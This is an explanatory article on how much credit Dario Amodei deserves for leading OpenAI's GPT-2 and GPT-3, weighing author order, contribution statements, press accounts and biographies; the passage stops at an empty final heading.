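# Did Dario Amodei lead GPT-2 and GPT-3 at OpenAI?

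## What the claim says and how research credit can be checked

Dario Amodei is the chief executive and a co-founder of Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude AI models. He previously worked at OpenAI, the laboratory behind ChatGPT, when it produced GPT-2 (2019) and GPT-3 (2020). Both are language models, programs trained to predict the next piece of a text, which can then write text and carry out tasks described in words. People often credit Amodei with leading the work on both. The usual wording comes from the biography on his website, which describes him as a former Vice President of Research at OpenAI who "led the development of large language models like GPT-2 and GPT-3".

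That sentence places the work at OpenAI but not strictly within his time as Vice President, so it would still be true if he had led GPT-2 in one post and GPT-3 in a higher one. The larger problem is that "led" can mean choosing the direction of the research, doing most of the work, running the team or having the idea, and a person can do any one of these without the others.

Amodei earned a doctorate in biophysics at Princeton, did postdoctoral research at Stanford's medical school and then worked as a senior research scientist at Google Brain, Google's deep-learning group. He joined OpenAI in 2016. On 29 December 2020 OpenAI (2020) announced that he was leaving "after nearly five years", though in the same notice its chief executive, Sam Altman, thanked him for four and a half years. The notice calls him "VP of Research", which establishes his title when he left but not when work on GPT-2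 began. Fortune (2023) reported that he founded Anthropic in 2021 with his sister Daniela and other former OpenAI employees.

### The GPT models

OpenAI released the first model in the series, now usually called GPT-1, in 2018. It had 117 million parameters, the adjustable numbers whose count is the usual measure of a model's size. Most language systems at the time learned each task from hand-labelled examples, which were scarce for many tasks. In *Improving Language Understanding by Generative Pre-Training*, Radford, Narasimhan and colleagues got around this shortage by first training the model to predict the text of more than 7,000 unpublished books, a stage called pre-training, and then training it a little further on labelled examples for each task. The model needed few design changes between tasks and beat the best earlier results on 9 of 12. Amodei is not one of the paper's four authors,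 and the standard claim does not include GPT-1.

GPT-2 was about thirteen times larger, at 1.5 billion parameters, and was trained without the second step. In *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, Radford, Wu and colleagues (2019) trained it only on the text of some 8 million web pages that users of the forum site Reddit had linked to and other users had rated well. They then tested it on translation, summarisation and question answering without training it for those tasks. It could do them to some degree, and larger versions did better. It also set new records on 7 of 8 standard tests of text prediction. OpenAI at first released only a much smaller version because it was concerned about malicious use of the full model.

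GPT-3 followed in May 2020 with 175 billion parameters, more than a hundred times as many as GPT-2. It was much stronger than earlier models at few-shot learning, in which a user puts a few worked examples of a task in the prompt and the model often carries on correctly with no further training. The team achieved this mostly by making a known kind of network much larger. A designer has an obvious claim to credit when a project depends on a new design, but when the main step is scale, more of the credit probably belongs to whoever decided to devote so much computing power to one model, and to the engineers who got a network of that size to train at all.

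### Four meanings of "led"

The jobs that "led" can refer to are these:

- *Directing*: deciding what a research project will try and how it will go about it.
- *Building*: writing the code, preparing the data and running the experiments.
- *Managing*: being responsible for the people, the schedule and the compute, meaning the computer processing available to the project.
- *Originating*: having, or first demonstrating, the idea on which the project rests.

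Several people can honestly be credited with leading the same project, as an invented example shows. A laboratory makes a program that identifies birds by their song. Two years earlier, Ruth had shown on a single laptop that a program trained on unlabelled recordings learns to tell a few species apart. Karim decides that the laboratory should try this with a thousand times as many recordings, chooses which versions to test and abandons the ones that fail. Ines writes the training code, cleans the recordings and runs the experiments. Tomas hired Ines, found the money for the computers and is responsible for meeting the deadline. Ten years later, Karim and Tomas could each write in a biography that they led the birdsong project. Ines's colleagues might say that she led it, since nobody else could have made it work, and Ruth could fairly object to any history that left her out. Real projects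 are messier, because people hold two or three of these jobs at once and share them with others.

Publishers have a standard vocabulary for such distinctions, the Contributor Role Taxonomy (CRediT). It lists 14 roles that a journal can ask authors to assign among themselves. *CRediT role descriptors*, from the American standards body NISO, gives the official definitions. Building falls under several roles, including Software, Data curation and Investigation, which includes performing the experiments. Managing is close to Project administration and overlaps somewhat with Resources, which covers providing computers.

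CRediT fits the other two less well. The word "leadership" appears in only one of its 14 definitions, that of Supervision: "Oversight and leadership responsibility for the research activity planning and execution". Karim and Tomas could both claim that. Conceptualization covers "Ideas, formulation or evolution of overarching research goals and aims", which puts Ruth's original insight and Karim's later steering under one heading. So CRediT divides building more finely than the fourfold split does, but it is coarser where the word "led" is most ambiguous. It helps check whether a description of someone's work omits a kind of labour, but a CRediT entry alone would not settle who directed a project.

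### Reading a machine-learning paper for credit

Machine learning has no single rule for ordering authors' names. The usual custom resembles one that Solen, Willett and McNutt describe for two neighbouring fields of computing in *Considering Contribution Statements in Visualization and HCI Research* (2026). Whoever did most of the work usually comes first, the principal supervisor comes last, and everyone else is ranked between them by contribution. Some fields use alphabetical order instead, and some papers mix the two systems, so a reader has to know which one a team followed before inferring anything from the order.

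There is decent evidence that author order roughly tracks work. *Writing Patterns Reveal a Hidden Division of Labor in Scientific Teams* (2025) examined 411,808 papers by teams of up to eight people and estimated each author's share of the writing from the typesetting commands in the papers' source files. The share fell steadily down the list of names, except that in large teams last authors contributed more than those in the middle. This measures only writing, and someone can write much of a paper without having built much of the system it describes. The eight-person limit also means that the study's range includes teams the size of the GPT-2 paper's, which had six authors, but not the GPT-3 paper's, which had 31.

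Being listed first on a paper is fairly good evidence that someone did the building, and often that they directed the work day to day. Last place is harder to interpret. *Authorship decision-making in the field of orthopedic surgery and sports medicine*, a survey of researchers, found that in 61.4 percent of studies the last author had provided the concept and supervision and taken responsibility for all stages of the project. In 3.8 percent, the last author was the most senior member of the group and had not contributed at all. Those percentages may not hold in an AI laboratory, but a last author there may likewise have directed the research, managed the group or merely outranked everyone else.

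Equal-contribution marks, the asterisks and daggers beside names, change how the author order should be read. They most often link people at the front. *Trends in Equal-Contribution Authorship* (2026) found that about 38 percent of the marked authors in the biomedical papers it counted were listed first or very near first. A smaller cluster was near the end, where the mark normally means shared seniority. The GPT-2 paper has a pair of each kind. The mark shows that the authors agreed to treat two contributions as equal, but not what either person did or how a pair at the front compares with a pair at the end.

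Apple's *Apple Intelligence Foundation Language Models* (2025) lists its contributors "in random order", so a name's position doesn't indicate how much that person contributed. The *HyperCLOVA X Technical Report* (2024), on a model from the South Korean company Naver, groups people by role and names separate leads for research, engineering, safety, product and technical matters. On a project organised like that, "led the development" could describe several people.

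A contributions statement, which lists the work each author did, is much more informative than any of this. It can show who designed the research and who wrote the code, which the order of names cannot. The GPT-3 paper has one, written in the team's own words rather than in CRediT's categories. But such statements have known weaknesses. Henry Sauermann and Carolin Haeussler compared them with author order in more than 12,000 articles and found that the two often did not match, according to Georgia Tech's *Contribution statements and author order on research studies still leave readers guessing*. The statements gave the type of work each person did but little information about how much effort it took, especially when several people were listed for the same task, or how much it mattered to the project's success. They also depend on the authors' honesty. In the orthopaedic survey, 67.2 percent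 of respondents agreed that a contributions statement does not prevent honorary authorship, the practice of listing someone who did not do the work.

None of these devices helps much in identifying who managed the work. The person who hired the team and secured the compute might be the last author, be named in the acknowledgements, or not appear in the paper at all.

### Which evidence deserves more weight

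When accounts of the same work differ, the most reasonable order of trust is a signed statement made at the time, then the author list, then reporting based on several witnesses, then later recollections, and finally biographies issued by the person's own company.

The signed statement ranks highest because of when it was written and who signed it. A team writes it while the work is fresh and before anyone knows how famous the result will be; the GPT-3 paper came out two and a half years before ChatGPT made such models widely known. Every co-author can object to the wording and has a reason to, since overstating one person's contribution reduces everyone else's share of the credit. But Solen and colleagues found that power differences between authors complicate these statements, and a junior engineer may well hesitate to dispute a line about a vice president. The author list has the same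 date and signatories, and ranks lower only because it contains much less information and its meaning depends on a custom that the team may not have followed.

Reporters who speak to several people from the same project can learn what papers leave out, such as who argued for the project and who controlled the computers. Such reporting may be the best evidence available of who managed the work. But it usually comes years later and relies on people with loyalties. OpenAI and Anthropic are now rivals, and most people who saw the work on GPT-2 and GPT-3 up close have worked for one or both. Agreement between someone who stayed at OpenAI and someone who left for Anthropic should therefore count for more than several matching accounts from one side.

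A single person's recollection has the same problem of distance, without the cross-checking, and is prone to bias. Herz, Dan and colleagues (2020), in *Authors overestimate their contribution to scientific work, demonstrating a strong bias*, found that most authors overrate their own share of a joint paper, wherever they appear in the author list. This is a reason to consider who benefits from a recollection. Self-interest is a less likely explanation when a researcher credits a colleague, especially one who now works for a competitor, than when he credits himself.

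OpenAI's notice of December 2020 is hard to place in the order. OpenAI knew who had done what and issued the notice within a year of GPT-3, but it was a farewell, and employers tend to be generous with credit when someone leaves. It probably belongs near the middle, above anything written from memory years afterwards.

Company biographies and biographies on a person's own website rank last as evidence. They may be accurate, but they are written to present their subject well, they compress years of work into a clause, and no co-author has to agree to them. The World Economic Forum's *Dario Amodei* page copies the sentence from his website word for word. The *Dario Amodei* page from Business Roundtable, an association of American chief executives, changes only "like" to "such as". Because the wording is so close, the three pages should count as one piece of evidence.

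## Who led the work on GPT-2

GPT-2 grew out of two earlier experiments by Alec Radford, a researcher at OpenAI. Dario Amodei is not credited on either, but when GPT-2 appeared in February 2019, he held one of the two senior places on its author list. He seems to have joined this line of research partway through, and it is hard to determine what he did after that.

### What Radford had already shown

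In the first experiment, described in OpenAI's *Unsupervised sentiment neuron* (2017), Radford and four colleagues trained a network to predict the next character in 82 million Amazon product reviews. Training took a month on four graphics processors. Although the training data did not mark which reviews were favourable, the team found that one of the network's 4,096 units tracked this. They could make the network write praise or complaints by setting this unit by hand. A simple classifier that used the network's units scored 91.8 percent on a standard sentiment test, above the previous best of 90.2, and needed 30 to 100 times fewer labelled examples to match older systems.

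The team suggested that large networks might learn a great deal just by predicting what comes next, an idea that all the GPT models are based on. Radford's co-authors were Rafał Józefowicz, Jack Clark and two OpenAI co-founders, Greg Brockman and chief scientist Ilya Sutskever.

That network did less well on long documents. For GPT-1, Radford switched to the transformer, a newer design from Google that handles long text better. The GPT-1 paper has four authors: Radford, Karthik Narasimhan, Tim Salimans and, in last place, Sutskever. Radford and colleagues also briefly tested what the model could do before any training on labelled examples. To see whether it could tell a favourable sentence from an unfavourable one, they added the word "very" to the end of the sentence and compared the probabilities the model gave to "positive" and "negative" as the next word. Scores on several tests of this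 kind rose steadily as pre-training went on. GPT-2's main finding, that a language model can do tasks nobody trained it for, is much the same observation, made on a bigger model trained on more varied text.

OpenAI's 2019 announcement, *Better language models and their implications*, describes GPT-2 as "a direct scale-up of GPT". The team made only small changes to the network's design, such as doubling the length of text it could take in at once. Amodei also appears to trace the series back to Alec Radford's work. On the Dwarkesh Podcast, he referred to the time "when Alec Radford was doing GPT-1", and he has little to gain from crediting someone else.

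Pre-training predates Radford's work. The GPT-1 paper cites two earlier groups that had trained a model to predict text and then adapted it to classify documents. Radford showed that the method worked across many kinds of task with hardly any redesign, which persuaded OpenAI to devote more computers to it.

### The names on the paper and the announcement

Six people signed the GPT-2 paper. The announcement has a somewhat different list.

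| Person | GPT-2 paper | OpenAI's announcement |
|---|---|---|
| Alec Radford | First author, one asterisk | First author |
| Jeffrey Wu | Second author, one asterisk | Second author |
| Rewon Child | Third author, no mark | In the thanks, for work on GPT-2 |
| David Luan | Fourth author, no mark | In the thanks, for work on GPT-2 |
| Dario Amodei | Fifth author, two asterisks | Third author |
| Ilya Sutskever | Last author, two asterisks | Last author |
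| Daniela Amodei | Absent | Fourth author |
| Jack Clark | Absent | Fifth author |
| Miles Brundage | Absent | Sixth author |
| Greg Brockman | Absent | In the thanks, for comments on drafts |

The paper's footnote explains both marks as "Equal contribution" but doesn't specify who is equal to whom. The team most likely used two marks to distinguish two pairs, with Radford equal to Wu and Amodei equal to Sutskever. Under the usual conventions, this would mean that Radford and Wu did most of the work, while Amodei and Sutskever shared a senior role.

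The GPT-2 paper has no contributions statement. Radford is the only author whose activities the main text mentions by name, in a joking footnote about his score on trivia questions that the team also gave GPT-2. In the acknowledgements, Radford and colleagues name ten Google employees who helped with the training infrastructure, so the six authors did not do all of the building themselves.

The team chose to mark Sutskever as Amodei's equal, which is hard to reconcile with saying that Amodei alone led GPT-2. But the shared mark doesn't show whether the two men did the same kind of work. Sutskever had worked with Radford on both earlier experiments and may have guided the research from the start, while Amodei supplied people, computing power or the push to scale up. Amodei's place may also partly reflect his rank at OpenAI.

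The announcement's author list is limited evidence on this point. Much of the post concerns misuse and release policy, and Clark and Brundage worked on policy rather than on the model. Amodei may be listed third because of his work on the model, on the policy or on the post itself. The list is more useful as evidence about his sister Daniela, whom it includes (as "Daniella"), and Brockman, whom it omits.

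### Who ran the language project

Seven years later, Keach Hagey and Berber Jin of the Wall Street Journal published the fullest account of how OpenAI managed the work. The Greek news outlet To Vima carried their article in English. They interviewed current and former employees of both OpenAI and Anthropic, so their account is better evidence than one side's recollections, though they rarely say who supplied which detail.

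As they tell it, Radford laid the groundwork for the GPT series, and Brockman then wanted to join the work. Dario Amodei, who was research director, wanted to keep him well away from it. Brockman appealed to Sam Altman, who lobbied Dario. Daniela Amodei, who was leading the language project with Radford, also told Brockman no. When Altman asked her about a compromise, she offered to give up her post rather than accept Brockman. Dario later listed reasons for excluding Brockman at a staff meeting, including that Radford didn't want to work with him. Radford was mortified that his preferences had been used in a dispute between executives. Altman and Brockman reluctantly gave way.

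If this is right, Dario Amodei had real authority over the project. He helped keep an OpenAI co-founder off it against the chief executive's wishes, and someone who supervised the work only in name would probably have lost that argument. But Daniela offered to resign as head, and if Dario had been running the project day to day, that offer would have been his to make. Her other work at OpenAI was in engineering management and recruiting, so most likely she ran the team while Radford led the research, though Hagey and Jin don't say this explicitly.

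They don't date the dispute either, but they place it after Radford's early work and before the launch of GPT-2. The February 2019 announcement is consistent with this, since it lists Daniela as an author but not Brockman. However, the "language project" may have continued into GPT-3, so some of the dispute could have happened then.

Some accounts name Dario Amodei, rather than Daniela, as the co-lead with Radford. They draw on the journalist Karen Hao's 2025 book about OpenAI, which describes the two men joining forces after GPT-1. The passage doesn't give them a joint title, but it does explain Amodei's motive. He was overseeing research on reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method that trains a model on people's judgements of its behaviour. His researchers had started by teaching a simulated figure to do backflips, and he wanted to move on to a language model strong enough to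 discuss human values with people. GPT-1 was too limited for this. According to Hao, Radford collected a larger and more varied body of text while Amodei and other safety researchers trained a series of bigger models. Amodei explained his reasons to Hao in 2019, so he didn't make them up after leaving OpenAI.

The two accounts are mostly compatible. Dario Amodei could have set the project's aim and pressed for scale from above, as Radford's partner in the research, while his sister and Radford headed the team. Hagey and Jin are the better source on the formal position, because they identify the post and describe someone offering to give it up. Dario probably did not hold the job of co-lead, though the term fairly describes his influence.

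Hao's suggestion that Amodei took part in the training himself is harder to check. The paper has only six authors, so unless the "other safety researchers" were Wu, Child or Luan, the people who trained the models were not named as authors. That would be odd for such a central job, and Hao may be crediting Amodei with work by people who reported to him.

A 2025 profile in Big Technology, based on more than two dozen interviews, describes Amodei's role in GPT-2 more cautiously than his role in GPT-3. It says he got "directly involved" in GPT-2 and uses the word "leadership" only for GPT-3. The profile also reports that OpenAI tuned GPT-2 with human feedback, Amodei's own method, but that tuning came later. The results in the GPT-2 paper come from a model that had only been pre-trained. Human feedback was a reason to want such a model, but the team did not use it to make the one it announced.

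### Research director, then Vice President

Amodei was not yet Vice President of Research when OpenAI announced GPT-2 on 14 February 2019. Hagey and Jin report that he asked for the promotion that year. Altman agreed and sent the board an email, which they date to November, saying that Amodei would report directly to him. Even if the title took effect some weeks before the email, that was still months after the GPT-2 announcement. Hao also places the promotion after GPT-2, soon after Amodei proposed using the whole of a new Microsoft supercomputer for GPT-3.

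Amodei was research director during the work on GPT-2, according to the Journal's reporters, or "a research director", according to Big Technology. The "a" matters a little, since OpenAI may have had more than one. Either way the post was senior, and his credit for GPT-2 doesn't depend on his having been Vice President. But a biography that says he led GPT-2 *as* Vice President gets the date wrong. The looser sentence on his website avoids that mistake, though most readers will probably assume he held the title during the work.

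When VentureBeat covered the launch, its reporter spoke to Radford and Wu by phone and described Radford as "language research lead at OpenAI". The article also lists a post for Radford at another company, Indico Data Solutions, so the reporter may not have taken these titles straight from OpenAI. Still, the description matches the Journal's later one of Radford as joint head of the language project, and the two come from quite different kinds of reporting.

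### Which kinds of leadership Amodei can claim

Amodei's best claim is to having *directed* GPT-2, though he shared that role. He wanted a stronger language model for his own research and had the authority to decide who worked on it. He also had reason to expect that a larger model would do better. He told Big Technology that he had seen "very smooth trends" in earlier speech recognition work at the Chinese company Baidu, where performance improved as the team made its models larger. But Sutskever's name has the same mark as Amodei's on the paper, and Radford had been pursuing this approach since at least 2017. The wider team was also interested in scale. Wu told VentureBeat that they wanted to find out whether larger models would keep improving or the gains would level off. It is safe to say that Amodei helped direct GPT-2 and probably fair to say that he co-directed it, but there isn't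 enough evidence to say that he was the main person deciding what the project would try.

Radford and Wu did most of the *building*, with Child and Luan. The team extracted and cleaned the text behind 45 million links, devised a way of encoding text that could handle any string of characters, and trained models of four sizes, adjusting the learning rate of each by hand. They also checked how much of the standard tests had leaked into the training text. Amodei may have done some of this. On the Dwarkesh Podcast in August 2023, he spoke of the period "when I was working on GPT-2 and GPT-3", which could describe either a hands-on researcher or a director. Only Hao's account puts him close to the training, and the order of authors does not suggest that he did most of it.

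Dario Amodei was responsible for the work at the level above the project. Daniela Amodei and Radford headed the project itself, and Daniela probably handled more of the day-to-day management than Dario did. A biography that credits Dario with managing GPT-2 isn't wrong, since directors are responsible for what their teams produce, but it leaves out Daniela, who seems to have been the project's manager. This finding depends heavily on a single newspaper article. The announcement lists Daniela as an author, which is consistent with the finding but doesn't establish it independently.

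Amodei did not *originate* GPT-2. Radford had shown that a network trained to predict text learns things nobody labelled for it, and then, with GPT-1, that the resulting model could begin to do tasks without further training. Amodei's strongest claim to originating GPT-2 is that it also depended on the idea that bigger models do better, which he had come to believe at Baidu. However, his evidence came from speech recognition, and the GPT-2 paper acknowledges that other researchers had already measured similar trends in several kinds of network.

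## Who led the work on GPT-3

It is much easier to establish who led GPT-3 than who led GPT-2, because the GPT-3 paper records who did what. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann et al., 2020) lists contributions in 26 short entries near the end of the main text, and the last one reads, "Dario Amodei designed and led the research." The other 25 show how much of the building other people did and whose ideas the project rested on. Amodei was also one of the paper's authors, which matters when weighing the credit it gives him.

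### The order of the names

The paper has 31 authors. Asterisks mark the first four, Tom Brown, Benjamin Mann, Nick Ryder and Melanie Subbiah, as equal contributors. In the NeurIPS conference version, Ilya Sutskever comes second to last and Amodei last. On the GPT-2 paper the two were in the opposite order and shared a mark. The GPT-3 list has no such mark at the end, so the team most likely saw Amodei as the senior author this time. (Jared Kaplan, in fifth place, has a dagger, but it only shows that he also worked at Johns Hopkins University.)

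Author order is less useful on a list this long. Sam McCandlish and Alec Radford are 28th and 29th, and the list alone doesn't show whether they were senior figures or minor contributors. The people marked as equal contributors at the front of the list also did quite different jobs. Brown and Mann worked on the models, the training runs and the tests. Ryder worked on the models and training runs and helped write the paper. Subbiah worked on the tests, where she is listed first of eight, and on beam search, a method for choosing among the answers a model could write.

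### What the team credited to each person

The table sorts the entries for seven of the authors by kind of work. "Test tasks" are the translation exercises, quizzes and other problems that the team gave the models after training.

| Person | Directing and advising | Building and testing | Originating | Writing the paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei | Designed and led the research | Models and training infrastructure; pre-training experiments; test tasks | None | Yes |
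| Tom Brown | None | Models and training infrastructure; pre-training experiments; test tasks | None | Yes |
| Benjamin Mann | None | Models and training infrastructure; pre-training experiments; test tasks; training data; data sampling | None | No |
| Alec Radford | Advised the project on language processing; suggested tasks | Training data; showed the benefit of one training technique (weight decay) | First demonstrated few-shot learning in language models | Yes |
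| Jared Kaplan | Helped guide the choice of model and data size | Test tasks; studies of how models learn from examples in the prompt | Predicted, with McCandlish, that a giant language model would keep improving | Yes |
| Sam McCandlish | Led the analysis of scaling; helped guide the choice of model and data size; advised two colleagues | Test tasks; studies of how models learn from examples in the prompt | Predicted, with Kaplan, that a giant language model would keep improving | Yes |
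| Ilya Sutskever | Advised five colleagues | None | Early advocate of scaling up this family of models | No |

Only three of the 26 entries use the word "led": Jack Clark's for the analysis of ethical impacts, McCandlish's for the analysis of scaling, and Amodei's for the research as a whole. But Kaplan and McCandlish shared some of the directing, because they used their measurements to help decide how big the model should be and how much text it needed.

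Building GPT-3 was a large collective job. A model with 175 billion parameters doesn't fit in the memory of one graphics processor, so the team split it across many, dividing both the individual layers and the stack of layers. Seven people worked on this and the rest of the training system: Brown, Mann, Prafulla Dhariwal, Amodei, Ryder, Daniel Ziegler and Jeffrey Wu. Mann and Radford prepared the training text. The biggest part came from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, which the team filtered from 45 terabytes down to 570 gigabytes. Six more authors tuned OpenAI's computer clusters to run the largest models, and others wrote low-level code or designed parts of the network.

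Amodei is named in three of the building entries, which is surprising for a vice president, but he plausibly did some of this work. Greg Diamos, who helped hire him at Baidu, told Big Technology that he had looked at Amodei's code from Stanford and thought its author must be "an amazingly good programmer". The entries don't show how much Amodei did. He is fourth of seven names on the models and infrastructure and second of four on the pre-training experiments, with Brown first on both. If the order within an entry reflects effort, which the team doesn't specify, Brown did the most on both. Mann had the widest range of building jobs. Amodei was probably a working member of the engineering group, but there isn't a good case for calling him its main builder.

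Nobody credited Amodei with originating anything in GPT-3. The statement credits Radford with the central idea: he "originally demonstrated few-shot learning occurs in language models". His demonstration was far from a usable system. GPT-2 had answered only 4 percent of the questions correctly on Natural Questions, a test of factual knowledge. GPT-3 reached 29.9 percent when the prompt included worked examples. Most of the work on GPT-3 went into strengthening a weak effect, and the team expected more scale to do this largely because of Kaplan and McCandlish.

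### How the scaling laws shaped the model

OpenAI published their measurements in January 2020, four months before the GPT-3 paper. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained models ranging from under a thousand parameters to 1.5 billion, on between 22 million and 23 billion tokens of text. (A token is a word or part of one.) They then measured each model's loss, a number for how badly it predicts the next token. When neither data nor training time was the bottleneck, the loss followed a simple formula:

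$$L(N) = \left(\frac{N_c}{N}\right)^{0.076}$$

Here $N$ is the number of parameters and $N_c$ is a constant. Each doubling of the model's size reduces the loss by about 5 percent. The team saw no sign of this trend levelling off at the largest sizes they tried, which gave them some reason to extend it to models that nobody had built.

A second result bore more directly on GPT-3's design. Kaplan and colleagues found that the best model size grows roughly in proportion to $C^{0.73}$ and the amount of text to $C^{0.27}$, where $C$ is compute. A laboratory with ten times as much compute should therefore train a model about 5.4 times as large on about 1.9 times as much text. With the same compute, it was better to train a very large model and stop early than to train a smaller one until it stopped improving.

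Brown and colleagues followed this advice. They compared one of their smaller GPT-3 models, with 2.7 billion parameters, to RoBERTa-Large, an earlier language model with 355 million. The two took about the same compute to train, but the GPT-3 model was more than seven times as large and processed less than a sixth as much text. The team trained eight sizes of GPT-3, each on 300 billion tokens, and found that the trend continued, with at most a slight bend, over another hundredfold increase in compute.

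The scaling laws predicted the loss, but a lower loss doesn't guarantee that a model can pick up a new task from a few examples. In the GPT-3 paper, the team said only that it was "plausible" that this ability would improve as strongly with size. So somebody had to decide that the possibility was worth an enormous training run and plan the experiments to test it. "Designed and led the research" presumably refers to that work.

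The scaling-laws paper also helps in judging this phrase. In its contributions note, Kaplan and McCandlish "led the research" and Amodei, the last of ten authors, "provided guidance throughout the project". All ten later co-wrote the GPT-3 paper. They evidently distinguished between guiding a project and leading it, and in January they gave Amodei the weaker description. That makes it harder to dismiss the stronger one in May as a courtesy to a vice president. A biography saying he led the scaling-laws research would be wrong by the team's own account.

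### Whether the contributions statement is reliable

There is some reason to distrust the sentence about Amodei. He is listed first among the ten people who wrote the paper, so he may have drafted that sentence himself. Five of the other nine (Brown, McCandlish, Kaplan, Amanda Askell and Clark) later went to Anthropic with him.

The GPT-3 paper came out in May 2020, before the split at OpenAI but after the quarrels had begun. Hagey and Jin report in the Wall Street Journal that Amodei told people Sam Altman underplayed his role. When Altman agreed to promote Amodei in November 2019, he told the board that Amodei would get the same publicity as Greg Brockman and Sutskever. By March 2020, relations among the executives were so tense that Altman asked them to write reviews of one another. Amodei therefore had a clear reason to want the paper to credit him for his work.

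Sutskever is still the best reason to trust the statement. As a co-founder, he had no need to defer to a vice president and no obvious reason to do Amodei a favour. According to Hagey and Jin, Amodei agreed in 2018 to stay at OpenAI only if Altman promised that Sutskever and Brockman would not be in charge. Yet Sutskever put his name to a paper that describes him as an early advocate and adviser and Amodei as the leader. Radford, who also stayed at OpenAI after the split, signed the paper and helped write it.

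The statement is strong evidence that Amodei directed GPT-3. A false claim about who led the whole project would have been obvious to 30 other people, several of them in a position to object. The entries about building are slightly weaker evidence, because an exaggeration there would be smaller and few colleagues would know exactly how much code he had written.

### Compute, people and what Amodei did not control

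The contributions statement has no entry for managing the project. The best account of who led it is Alex Kantrowitz's profile of Amodei in Big Technology. Kantrowitz reports that OpenAI entrusted Amodei with leading GPT-3 and gave him 50 to 60 percent of the company's compute for it. He describes GPT-3 as "a 100x project costing tens of millions of dollars".

The hundredfold figure agrees well with the paper. Brown and colleagues measured compute in petaflop/s-days. One petaflop/s-day is a million billion calculations per second for a whole day. Training GPT-2 took tens of petaflop/s-days, and training GPT-3 took 3,640. They also trained a GPT-3 model with 1.3 billion parameters, close to GPT-2's size. It took 27.5 petaflop/s-days, so the full model needed about 130 times as much compute as the smaller one.

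The 50 to 60 percent figure is harder to check because Kantrowitz gives no source for it and doesn't specify the period it covers. In Karen Hao's account, Amodei proposed using all of a new Microsoft supercomputer, which suggests he asked for a larger share, but not that he received it. The GPT-3 team wrote that they trained on "part of a high-bandwidth cluster provided by Microsoft". Even if the true share was somewhat lower than 50 to 60 percent, it was a remarkable amount for one project, and control over it gave Amodei a kind of authority that he isn't known to have had over GPT-2.

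He also restricted who could see the work. Z Finance's *Anthropic创始人的“抽象”B面* (2026), a Chinese translation of a report by the technology news site The Information, describes him keeping many of his team's code repositories and chat channels private while OpenAI still encouraged staff to share their research. According to the report, Amodei's safety team worried before GPT-3's training began that the model might reach artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can, and this delayed Microsoft's billion-dollar investment in OpenAI by several months. Microsoft announced the investment in July 2019, so planning for GPT-3 was probably under way by the first half of that year, when Amodei was still research director. He seems to have begun the project in that post and finished it as Vice President of Research.

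Amodei led the development of GPT-3 but did not have full control over it. According to Big Technology, decisions about releases, personnel, deployment and OpenAI's public image were outside his control, and he told Kantrowitz that these "are not things that you control just by training the models". In 2020, for example, while selected customers were trying GPT-3 privately, Amodei had to ask Altman for the list of those OpenAI had approved. He later said that he had found a longer list Altman hadn't mentioned. This account comes from *一场改变AI格局的决裂！OpenAI与Anthropic的隐秘恩怨往事*, which Long Yue wrote for the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn to summarize an article by Kevin Roose in The Atlantic.

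It is less clear who managed the staff day to day. Daniela Amodei had headed the language project with Radford around the time of GPT-2, and Long describes her taking over more technical teams in the following years. Some of the people who built GPT-3 may well have reported to her, but "Language Models are Few-Shot Learners" does not name her in its author list or acknowledgements. It does thank David Luan, who had worked on GPT-2, for "initial support in scaling up this project", so Dario Amodei may have had help organising it at the start. It also thanks Brockman for helping to run evaluations. The Amodeis had fought to keep Brockman off the language project, so either that ban had lapsed by 2020 or it had never covered work on the company's infrastructure.

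### "Big Blob of Compute"

Roose's article offers some support for giving Amodei part of the credit for originating GPT-3, although the GPT-3 team gave him none. In 2017 Amodei wrote a 26-page internal paper called "Big Blob of Compute". According to Long's summary, he argued that machine intelligence is essentially a matter of scale and that larger models are smarter. Long adds that the paper pushed OpenAI towards large language models and laid the foundation for GPT-2 and GPT-3.

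Roose's evidence is better than most on this subject. He interviewed more than 150 people for a book, *The AGI Chronicles*, and obtained internal emails and chat records, according to QbitAI's *Altman与Dario闹掰内幕曝光，信息量巨大* (2026), another Chinese summary of the article. If Amodei was making this argument in 2017, he believed in scale before OpenAI had released any GPT model.

Amodei's early belief in scale is weak evidence that he originated GPT-3. Sutskever held a similar belief, and the GPT-3 paper names him, not Amodei, as an early advocate. Amodei co-wrote that paper and could have asked for a line about his own essay. His general argument also left open how quickly a language model would improve with scale and how much of a computing budget should go into its size. Kaplan and McCandlish answered those questions by measuring. Radford's experiments explain OpenAI's move towards language models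 at least as well as Amodei's argument does, since they showed that the approach worked.

The two summaries also differ on Amodei's part in the models. Long calls him a core driver of GPT-2 and GPT-3. QbitAI calls him one of the core drivers of OpenAI's early strategy of building large models, and says only that he had a part in GPT-2 and GPT-3. Since both were condensing the same article, neither phrase reliably shows how Roose described the leadership of GPT-3.

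Amodei may have influenced the ideas behind GPT-3 mainly through the group he ran. The chapter *Gods and Demons* in Hao's *Empire of AI* (2025) lists scaling laws among several OpenAI successes that began as AI safety projects, and safety research was Amodei's area. Long also attributes the scaling laws to Amodei's team and says Kaplan was responsible for the research. It would be fair to say that Amodei argued early for scale and backed the people who worked out what it would achieve. However, Kaplan and McCandlish made the prediction on which GPT-3 depended.

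## How OpenAI, Anthropic and the press word the credit

When Amodei left OpenAI in December 2020, the company praised him in its farewell notice for "collaborating with the team to build GPT-2 and GPT-3", but did not write that he had led either. This wording is much weaker than the sentence on his website. For GPT-3, it is also weaker than the credit in the paper published seven months earlier, where the team wrote that he designed and led the research.

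OpenAI used the language of leadership elsewhere in the same notice. It praised Mira Murati, who was taking charge of research, product and partnerships, for her "strong leadership" in launching the company's first commercial product. It also called Amodei a "co-leader", with Ilya Sutskever, in setting the direction of OpenAI's research, but did not describe him as a leader of GPT-2 or GPT-3.

It is roughly right to say that Amodei and Sutskever directed GPT-2 together, since their names share a mark on the paper. Sutskever had a smaller role in GPT-3, and "Language Models are Few-Shot Learners" describes him as an early advocate and adviser. A reader who combines the two descriptions could wrongly conclude that the two men directed both models together.

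OpenAI may have had a commercial reason for the weaker wording. It had just started selling access to its models, and Amodei was leaving with several colleagues to start a new project. Customers might have wondered who would make GPT-3's successor if they read that its leader was going. Or the company may have wanted to share the credit with the people who stayed. Amodei also described the work as shared when he told coworkers he was proud of "the work we've done together".

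### How Sutskever dropped out of the biographies

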